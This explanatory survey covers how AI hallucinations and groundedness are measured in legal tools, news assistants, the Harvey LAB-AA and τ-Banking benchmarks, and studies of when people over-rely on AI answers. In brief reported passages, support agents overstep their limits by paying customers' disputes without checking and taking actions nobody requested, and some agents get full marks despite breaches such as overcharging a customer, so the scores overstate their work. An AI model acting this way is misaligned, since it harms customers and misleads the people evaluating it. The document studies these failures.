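| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
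|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI had similarly low hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it left many questions without a full answer. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would therefore overestimate its safety. It could search only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Of its answers that were complete enough to count as either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated.

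Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances for mistakes. Length explains only part of the difference. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word had stayed the same, its figure in the last column would have risen from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

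The best-known legal hallucinations are the invented cases that some lawyers have cited in court. A product that doesn't invent cases can still mislead its users by citing a real case that doesn't support the claim.

One question was about people who obtain loans by fraud and then have to repay the lender's losses. Westlaw's answer was that a lender who takes back the collateral, such as a house, has recovered part of the money. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, but the Court had decided the opposite. A lawyer who followed the link would have found a real case on the right subject and had to read it to discover the mistake.

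Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. LexisNexis promised only that its links led to real documents, which didn't rule out these errors. The team points out that by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be free of hallucinations.

Their definition of groundedness is also stricter than the usual one in computer science. If a product finds an overruled case and reports it faithfully, the answer is grounded in the usual sense, but the team counted it as a hallucination because the case is no longer good law. Their hallucination rates therefore combine false statements, citations that don't support the claim, and outdated law, so they aren't comparable with scores on FACTS Grounding.

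The products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the team could often work out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant cases and then misread them, so a better search engine would probably have helped it less than it would have helped Lexis+ AI.

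The team also noticed that Westlaw often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database flagged as bad law. A filter like this would improve citation precision by removing bad citations, but it would leave the false claim in place and take away the link a lawyer could have used to check it.

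### How the vendors responded

The first published results didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company granted access after those results came out, and the team ran the same questions on the product in late May 2024. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as either of the two legal products tested earlier. While adding Westlaw, the team also rechecked every answer it had labelled as hallucinated, but the results changed little. The accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI, for example, rose from 19% to 20%.

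LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the team finished testing the first. The company restated its narrow claim more clearly, saying that it promised "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, who tracks what legal technology companies say about hallucinations, found that most of the vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

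The error rates are now out of date, since Westlaw's product appears to have run on GPT-4, which several generations of models have since replaced. The team's distinction between whether a citation is real and whether it supports the claim is still useful, because newer products can fail in the same way, even if less often.

### Journalists judge four news assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a similar exercise for news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They all asked the assistants the same 30 questions from real audiences and collected the answers in May and June 2025.

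Journalists at the broadcasters evaluated 2,709 answers on five criteria:

- whether the facts and quotations were accurate
- whether the sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether the assistant added opinions of its own to a broadcaster's reporting
- whether the answer gave enough context for someone who didn't know the subject

For each criterion, they could record no problem, some problem or a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Sourcing problems included missing sources, sources that didn't support a claim, and false statements about where information came from.

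| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figures considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers would have had a significant problem, rather than 45%, and about 18% would have had a significant problem with sourcing. The overall figure of 45% therefore doesn't represent any of the four products well.

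The test also differed from ordinary use because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Most people don't include such a request, and it gave the assistants an extra chance to fail, because they could claim to have used a broadcaster's reporting when they hadn't.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the results. They were assessing how rival sources of news treated their work, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use that work. This might have made some journalists stricter in borderline cases, but it is unlikely to explain why Gemini did so much worse than the other three assistants, because the same broadcasters judged all four.

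The results showed some signs of progress. In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, the broadcaster's journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers. In the new study, the figure for the BBC's share of the answers was 37%. The comparison isn't exact, because the organisers had adapted the method for an international study.

Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The companies have since updated their assistants, so the 2025 figures can't show which one is best now. Full Fact ran daily tests in 2026 with different chatbots and questions, and also found outdated information presented as current.

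### What experts notice that automatic checks can miss

Many automatic checks look for a passage in the source that supports each claim. An answer can pass such a check and still be wrong, as these examples from the two studies show:

| Answer | What the source contained | What the expert noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot: NATO has 30 members and Sweden hasn't joined | A 2023 news story with the same information | Sweden joined in 2024, which brought the number to 32 |
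| Westlaw: a federal appeals court ruled that using the interest on clients' trust accounts for charity is automatically a taking of property | The ruling, by a panel of the court's judges | A larger group of judges from the same court had overruled the panel |
| Lexis+ AI: Missouri has made it a crime to sleep on state land without permission | A description of the law, in a court decision | The court struck down the law in that same decision |
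| Gemini: Elon Musk allegedly gave a Nazi salute | Similar words in a Radio France programme | The programme was satire |

The sources on NATO and the trust accounts were out of date, and a checker could not have found this out by reading them alone. A checker needs to know what happened later or look it up. A good legal database can help by linking each case to later ones that overrule it, but someone still has to work out whether the later ruling affects the point in question.

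The Missouri answer left out context that would have reversed its meaning. Magesh and colleagues rejected automatic grading partly because models couldn't reliably tell a court's decision from other material in its opinion, such as a summary of the facts. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one given the full text would probably detect that the court had struck down the law, but a checker given only the passage describing the law would still miss it.

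Gemini's answer is the most complicated example. Its link went to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*, which a simple citation check would have caught. But correcting the link wouldn't have fixed the answer, which used a comedian's joke as evidence for a serious allegation and slightly altered the quotation. The Radio France journalist objected that the assistant was spreading false information in the broadcaster's name.

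Assistants sometimes draw unsupported conclusions from what a source doesn't mention. When asked the same question about Musk, Perplexity found nothing about a salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors in the study, classifies this as a failure of logic, since a lack of coverage doesn't show that something didn't happen.

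### Cost, agreement and choice of questions

Expert checking takes a lot of work. The legal team put 202 questions to four systems and got 808 answers. They had to submit the questions to the commercial products by hand because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access. If an expert needed 15 minutes to read each answer and check its sources, grading them all once would take about 200 hours. The EBU could collect more than three times as many answers because 22 organisations shared the work.

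Expert checking also takes so long that the results can be out of date by the time they are published. When the legal study appeared in a journal, about a year after the tests, LexisNexis had replaced the version of Lexis+ AI that the team used. An automatic test, by contrast, can be rerun on the day a company releases a new model.

Experts don't always agree, so the legal team had a fourth grader label 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels. The labels matched in 41 cases, or 85.4%. Some matches would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

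kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team reported a kappa of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. The current judges in FACTS Grounding agreed with human raters less often, even though they had two labels rather than three. But the legal sample had only 48 answers, so the true rate of agreement between the graders could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

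It is harder to agree on how serious an error is than on whether there is one. In one answer for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", while the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The RTVE journalist called this a very relevant nuance, but another journalist might have ignored it. Such judgments affect the news study's headline figure, which is that 45% of answers had a significant problem. When problems of any kind are counted, the figure is 81%.

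The choice of questions matters at least as much. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The six easiest questions averaged 15% and the six hardest 44%, so the EBU could have reported a rate about three times as high with one set as with the other, using the same assistants and journalists.

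The legal team deliberately made its questions hard to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations. Difficult questions are a fair test of that claim, but the team acknowledges that the resulting rates don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The comparison between products is more informative than the rates because each product was tested on the same questions, although a different product could do better on a different mix of questions.

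### A legal benchmark that gives no credit for hallucinated work

Newer legal products do more than answer questions. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026 to test whether agents can complete whole pieces of legal work. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example in which a client is buying a software company for $458 million. The agent has to search the software company's contracts for clauses that apply when its ownership changes, assess the risks and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

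The grading checklist for this memo has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. The memo passes only if it meets all 57. This rule measures task completion, but a memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented contract clause that no criterion covers.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, called Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks. Version 1.0 had no separate check for hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but fully passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models didn't fully pass any tasks.

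Harvey then asked legal experts to choose between pairs of thorough answers, and found that hallucinations were a main factor in their choices. Version 1.1 therefore checks for them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the steps:

1. Three judge models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the work on every criterion.
2. A separate judge lists statements that contradict the client's documents, attribute something to a document that isn't there, or make specific claims about the case without any basis in the documents.
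3. Another judge re-examines each statement on the list, dismisses weak objections and rates the remaining errors as material or minor. A material error would mislead a reader on a point of substance.
4. If there is a material hallucination, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the three judges who found that the work met every criterion.

If two of three judges pass a memo on every criterion and the third fails it on one, the memo scores 2/3. Any material hallucination reduces the score to 0.

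This rule requires both groundedness and task completion, whereas an average would let one offset the other. A vague memo would fail the criteria, and a memo with an invented clause would fail however well it covered everything else. The refund assistant that paid the customer but invented a 60-day window would get no credit under a rule like this, because a later customer could lose money by relying on that window.

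But a zero doesn't show what went wrong. A memo that misses one criterion gets the same score as one that misses all of them and invents ten clauses. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes the share of criteria met and the number of hallucinations separately, along with a score that allows for one or two missed criteria.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page listed these results in early December 2026, all at the models' maximum effort:

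| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Even the leading model failed most tasks, and hallucinations rarely caused the failures. A typical task has 55 criteria, so a model that meets 94.4% of them misses about three per task.

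The page doesn't give scores without the hallucination rule, and comparing the two versions of the benchmark doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the tasks and judges also changed. But Astra for Law had about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks, so the rule could have lowered its score by at most about three percentage points.

Muse Spark 1.3 came tenth, although it met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15. It had about 200 material hallucinations. If they had been scattered at random, only about 19% of its tasks would have been free of them. Some tasks probably contained several, which would leave more tasks unaffected. Even so, the rule almost certainly lowered Muse Spark's score much more than Astra for Law's.

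The hallucination counts call for some caution. Every OpenAI model in the top 15 averaged less than 0.1 material hallucinations per task, while every model from another company averaged at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may be that much better at keeping to the documents, but the hallucination check relies on GPT-6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, which might overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. Artificial Analysis found very little favouritism among the three judges that grade the criteria, but grading criteria is a different task from checking for hallucinations. Repeating the hallucination check with another company's model, and having lawyers review a sample of the results, would help settle the question.

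The check also covers only the client's documents, not case law or statutes. A memo that cited *Robers* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided could still get full marks, unless one of the criteria covered that point.

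## τ-Banking: finding the policy, then acting on it

τ-Banking, published in March 2026 by Quan Shi, Alexandra Zytek and colleagues at Sierra, tests whether a bank's AI support agent can find the right policy, understand it and act on it. A lawyer can correct a memo before anyone relies on it, but the support agent changes the customer's account directly, so a mistake at any step can leave the customer with the wrong result. The benchmark is part of τ-Knowledge, an extension of τ-bench, and its tasks take place at a fictional bank called Rho-Bank.

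τ-bench gives its agents the whole policy at the start. Rho-Bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. Each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and the longest requires 33 calls.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names such as close_debit_card_4721, and the agent has to find a tool's exact name and unlock it before using it. The digits make the name almost impossible to guess, so an agent that closes a card has almost certainly found the page where the tool is listed.

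Language models wrote most of the documents from a single database of products, fees and rules, which helped keep them consistent. People then built the tasks with some help from models. Two reviewers who hadn't worked on the tasks checked each one and completed it by hand at least once.

### A lost wallet

In one task, a customer called Liang Jinhai has lost a wallet. In the paper's sample run, GPT-5.2 plays both the agent and the customer:

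1. Liang thinks two debit cards were in the wallet. The agent searches for the rules on lost cards and suggests freezing both, since the wallet may still turn up.
2. Liang agrees and gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The agent checks these, unlocks the tools it needs and freezes the cards. It also notices that Liang has a credit card and asks whether that was in the wallet too.
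3. It was. The agent searches again and orders a replacement for the credit card.
4. Liang gives up looking and asks for new debit cards. Another search turns up a rule for entry-level accounts, which one of Liang's accounts is. The customer has to wait 48 hours after closing a card before ordering another. The agent closes both cards but orders only one replacement.
5. Liang reports that the new card has arrived, and the agent activates it.

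The paper doesn't report whether this run passed. For most tasks, a program compares the final database with the expected one. For the rest, it checks that the agent took the required actions, according to the *Tau2* page of Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests. If the agent had ordered both debit cards immediately, Liang might have been pleased, but the database would have contained an order that broke the 48-hour rule.

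The simulated customer often reveals new facts partway through a conversation. For example, a customer may find one of the missing cards in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen it. An agent that searches only at the beginning can't know which rules it will need later.

### Failing to find the rule or failing to apply it

The final database shows that a run failed, but not why. The agent may never have found the rule, or it may have found the rule and misapplied it. To separate these causes, the team varied what the agents received. The table gives the pass^1 for three models, all set to reason at length before acting:

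| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All 698 documents at once | Not tested | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| A terminal (command line) for searching the documents | 24.7% | 25.5% | 15.7% |
| Only the documents that the task requires | 39.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% |

Without documents, the agents passed about 2% of tasks on average, according to the paper, although the four scores it lists average 1.4%. These passes are weak evidence of banking knowledge, because two of the 97 tasks check only that an agent doesn't invent an answer when the information is missing. In τ-bench's shop tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o did almost as well without the policy as with it.

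Opus failed 75% of the time when it had to search for documents and 60% of the time when it was given the right ones. A perfect search could therefore have raised its score by roughly 15 points, but about four-fifths of its failures would have remained.

Given the right documents, GPT-5.2 passed 15.7% of the time without extended reasoning and 32.7% of the time when it reasoned at length. The documents were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model used them.

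One wrong change is enough to fail a task, so an agent can have a low pass rate even if it understood most of the policies. An agent with a 91% chance of getting each tool call right, independently of the others, would complete a ten-call task only 39% of the time.

Search may have contributed to more than a fifth of the failures, despite the four-fifths figure, because a run can go wrong in both ways. Suppose that a run passes only if Opus finds the documents it needs and then applies them correctly, and that it applies the right documents correctly 39.7% of the time. To score 24.7% overall, it would have to find them in about 62% of runs. Perfect search would then raise its score to about 40%, while perfect use of what it already finds would raise it to about 62%. This estimate crudely treats finding and applying as independent, but it suggests that applying the rules was the bigger obstacle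 for Opus.

Gemini 3 Pro's score more than doubled when it received the right documents, while GPT-5.2 gained only seven points. A bank using Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have gained more from better search than one using GPT-5.2.

Putting the whole collection in the model's context removes the need to search, but GPT-5.2 scored less than half as much this way as it did with a terminal. On average, fewer than 3% of the documents are relevant to a given task, so the model had to pick them out from hundreds of others about similar products. Its few successes were also hard to repeat. Its pass^2 was 2.2%, not far above the 1.4% expected if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task.

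How well a search works also depends on the agent using it. One search engine found 57% of the required documents when Opus wrote the queries, but only 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them without extended reasoning. Returning 20 documents per search instead of 10 made no clear difference to the scores.

The scores also don't measure how long the customer waits. With a terminal, GPT-5.2 took about 26 minutes per task and Opus took about three, although their pass rates were nearly the same.

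### Nine reliable tasks or thirteen?

The best pass^1 at launch, 25.5%, came from GPT-5.2 with a terminal. The best pass^4, 13.4%, came from the same model with a search engine that uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Sierra's later page on τ-Knowledge gives the launch figure for pass^4 as 9.3%, which is the pass^4 of GPT-5.2 with a terminal, not the best pass^4 at launch.

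Each agent attempted each task four times, so pass^4 is the share of tasks it solved all four times. GPT-5.2 solved 9 tasks all four times with the terminal and 13 with embeddings, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Having to search for documents reduced Opus's consistency more than its average score. Opus solved 26 tasks on all four attempts when it was given the required documents, but only nine when it had to find them with a terminal. That is a 65% drop, compared with a 38% drop in its average score.

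Part of this is arithmetic, because a lower chance of success on each attempt compounds over four in a row. But searching probably adds variation too. The agent words its queries differently on each run, so it may find the 48-hour rule on one attempt and miss it on the next. If it misses the rule and orders a card too soon, the lapse in groundedness leaves the task incomplete and makes the agent's results less consistent across runs.

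### Common mistakes

The team used language models to explain the failed runs and sort them by cause. The paper highlights four kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searching poorly or making assumptions | About 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Missing how products affect each other | About 14.5% | The agent chooses a savings account for its bonus rate, although another account's ordinary rate is higher |
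| Doing things in the wrong order | About 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so the bank rejects the request |
| Believing the customer without checking | About 4% | The agent pays out on disputes because the customer says that the bank has approved them |

These account for a little under half of the failures. The shares are rough, since they depend on a model's explanation of what went wrong.

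One sample task shows why finding every rule may not be enough. Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But Rho-Bank doesn't open business accounts for customers who have a closed account. To open a savings account, a customer must also have an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and after the closures Jordan's only remaining account would be 12 days old. The agent has to combine these rules from separate documents, open both new accounts first and explain the change to Jordan, who objects.

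The mistake of believing the customer is rarer but could be expensive. In the paper's example, the agent files a dispute and the bank's system reports that it is still under review. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking, although the only evidence they had from the bank contradicted the claim.

Errors by the simulated customer explain few of the failures. Two annotators read 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made a mistake serious enough to prevent success.

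### Scores by December 2026

By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, which means it solved 20 tasks every time. Sierra describes the pass^4 score as more than double the launch figure of 9.3%, but the best pass^4 at launch was 13.4%, and the increase over that is about 50%.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in the test. Each agent had one way to search in the launch runs, but could use keyword search, embeddings and a terminal together in the later runs. GPT-5.5 also seems to have searched better. It made about nine searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, and searched again when the conversation changed, for example when a frustrated customer mentioned a medical emergency. Weaker models often stuck to their original plan. Some also took the right actions and then added others nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while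 replacing a card.

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, which uses another name for the same test, listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. In its own set-up, Artificial Analysis runs each task five times, gives the model keyword search and a text-matching tool, and uses GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. It publishes only the average, so its scores don't show how many tasks the leading models solve every time.

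Sierra had also updated the tasks and corrected a grader that had incorrectly scored some runs in which the agent recovered from a setback. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted the new version in August, so the score of 51.3% isn't strictly comparable with the 25.5% at launch.

But the corrections probably don't explain much of the rise. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 24.8% on the corrected version with keyword search and medium reasoning, so the corrections had not made the test easy. The model solved 40 of the 97 tasks at least once, but its pass^4 was 11.5%.

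### An agent that learns from corrections

Tablan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could improve by keeping notes. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the note-keeping system they used. After each failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote down a rule about what to do in that situation. On later attempts, it could search these rules along with the bank's documents.

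Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. The bank's documents were available throughout, so the notes supplied something the agent had failed to find or work out from them. However, the agent was repeating tasks for which it had already received the correct actions, so the experiment shows that notes can help with repeated requests, but not whether they help with new kinds of request.

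Pass^4 can stay the same despite this improvement. If an agent fails a task once and then solves it three times, its pass^1 on that task is 75%, its pass^2 is 50% and its pass^3 is 25%, but its pass^4 is zero. With corrections, the weaker model Mistral Large solved 32 tasks at least once, up from 13 without notes, yet its pass^4 stayed at 3.1%.

The team therefore also measured how often an agent that had solved a task solved it again on the next attempt. Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without them. This measure is more informative than pass^4 for an agent that learns, because it doesn't count failures from before the agent learned the rule.

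### Right action, wrong explanation

τ-Banking doesn't score groundedness separately. It infers from the agent's actions that the agent used the documents, which is reasonable because the tool names are hidden and the rules are hard to guess. But this covers only the information that affects the database. The agent in the lost-wallet task could close both cards, order the right replacement and then tell Liang to wait 24 hours for the other one instead of 48. The database would be correct, but Liang would come back a day too early.

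Such errors occur in τ-bench's airline tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 63 runs in which Mistral Large 3 got full marks but a model judge flagged a breach of procedure, and confirmed the breach in 60. In one, the agent told a customer with Gold status that one bag was free, when the policy allowed three or four. In another, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. These are selected cases from one model, so they don't show how common such errors are in τ-Banking.

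Some breaches don't matter to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench and found agents that did arithmetic themselves instead of using the required calculator. In one example, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. A tester who counted all breaches equally would give this the same weight as the $140 overcharge.

Checking the agent's messages as well as the database would catch more of the harmful errors. Li and colleagues do this for 30 of their 507 business tasks, using a yes-or-no question about something the final reply must contain or get right. A question about the waiting period would catch the false statement to Liang but miss false statements about anything else.

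A fuller test would check every claim in the agent's messages against the bank's documents, as Harvey LAB-AA does for legal work. Harvey LAB-AA's results suggest that this check could change how the leading banking agents compare. Muse Spark 1.3 came within a point of the top score on τ-Banking, but it had far more material hallucinations on Harvey LAB-AA than the leader there.

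## Experiments on when people accept wrong answers

If a bank's support agent tells Liang the waiting time is 24 hours when it is 48, the mistake does harm only if Liang believes it. τ-Banking can't measure whether a person would believe it, because a language model plays Liang. To find out, researchers recruit participants, show them both right and wrong AI answers, and record what they do.

### How the experiments work

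Many of these experiments use a design from psychology called the judge-advisor paradigm. In its full form it has three steps:

1. A participant answers a question alone.
2. The participant sees an AI's answer, which the researchers know to be right or wrong.
3. The participant gives a final answer, either keeping the original one or switching.

Step 1 matters because people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. A customer who already believes the refund window is 30 days would have given that answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. If an experiment skips step 1, a separate group that works without AI can serve as the comparison.

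Two rates describe the mistakes that participants make:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers shown

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers shown

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the terms "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override" for the same two mistakes.

A single acceptance rate can't replace these two figures. Suppose three customers each receive 100 answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and each customer accepts 80 of them:

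| Customer | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% |
| Cara | 60 | 20 | 25% | 100% |

Ana makes no mistakes. Ben does no better than someone who accepts answers at random, and Cara does worse than if she had accepted every answer. A trust questionnaire might not distinguish them either, since all three could honestly rate the assistant as fairly trustworthy.

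### "I'm not sure, but..."

One way to discourage over-reliance is to add expressions of uncertainty to an AI's answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from real Copilot replies and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. Participants in all four groups could search the web.

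Without any expressions of doubt, the AI made people better at the questions it got right and much worse at those it got wrong:

| Group | Correct on questions the AI got right | Correct on questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |

The comparison gives a rough estimate of how often the AI changed people's answers. Right advice cut the share of people who were wrong from 22.1% to 11.5%, while wrong advice cut the share who were right from 64.7% to 33.0%. In both cases, about half of the participants who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI seem to have moved towards its answer. One likely reason is that they did less research. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on the participant's own web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers expressing no doubt.

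When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' agreement with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8% and their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Participants' trust ratings barely changed (3.90 out of 5 without doubt and 3.86 with first-person doubt), so a company that relied on these ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

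The benefit of expressing doubt depends on how often the AI is wrong. Within the first-person group, an expression of doubt raised accuracy on wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and lowered it on right answers by 3.0. This raises overall accuracy when half of the answers are wrong. If the same effects held for an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time, random expressions of doubt would lower its users' accuracy by about two points. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they show why doubt needs to appear mainly on wrong answers. That requires discrimination, which was weak in many agents in the Princeton study.

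Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed existing research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings, which never vary, had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. O'Laughlin works at the consultancy Analysis Group, which announced the paper in October (Analysis Group, 2026).

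More detailed warnings can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions and tested three ways of displaying the model's uncertainty. Without any display, participants accepted 82.7% of right answers and 51.7% of wrong ones. Highlighting uncertain words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step left agreement unchanged, but people opened a link on only 32% of questions, down from 56%. None of the displays measurably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have led people to judge the answer from the display instead of checking other sources, which is risky because models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

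### What readers infer from an explanation

The probability that a language model assigns to an answer partly indicates whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. The 301 participants each read answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

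The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Other answers were a single sentence with no explanation, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

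Readers were less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". To simulate a model whose wording always matched its internal confidence, the team then analysed only the cases where the two matched. In those cases, readers were better at judging which answers were right.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Participants had only the model's text and their own knowledge, and few were experts. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is useful mainly to people who can then look it up or ask someone else.

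The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now. The researchers also chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Newer models may express their confidence better, but long, fluent explanations could still impress readers more than they inform them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which got four wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

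| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate would not have shown this benefit, because it was 73% with neither explanations nor sources and 71% with sources only.

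Participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no supporting material, probably because of the choice of questions. The team used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

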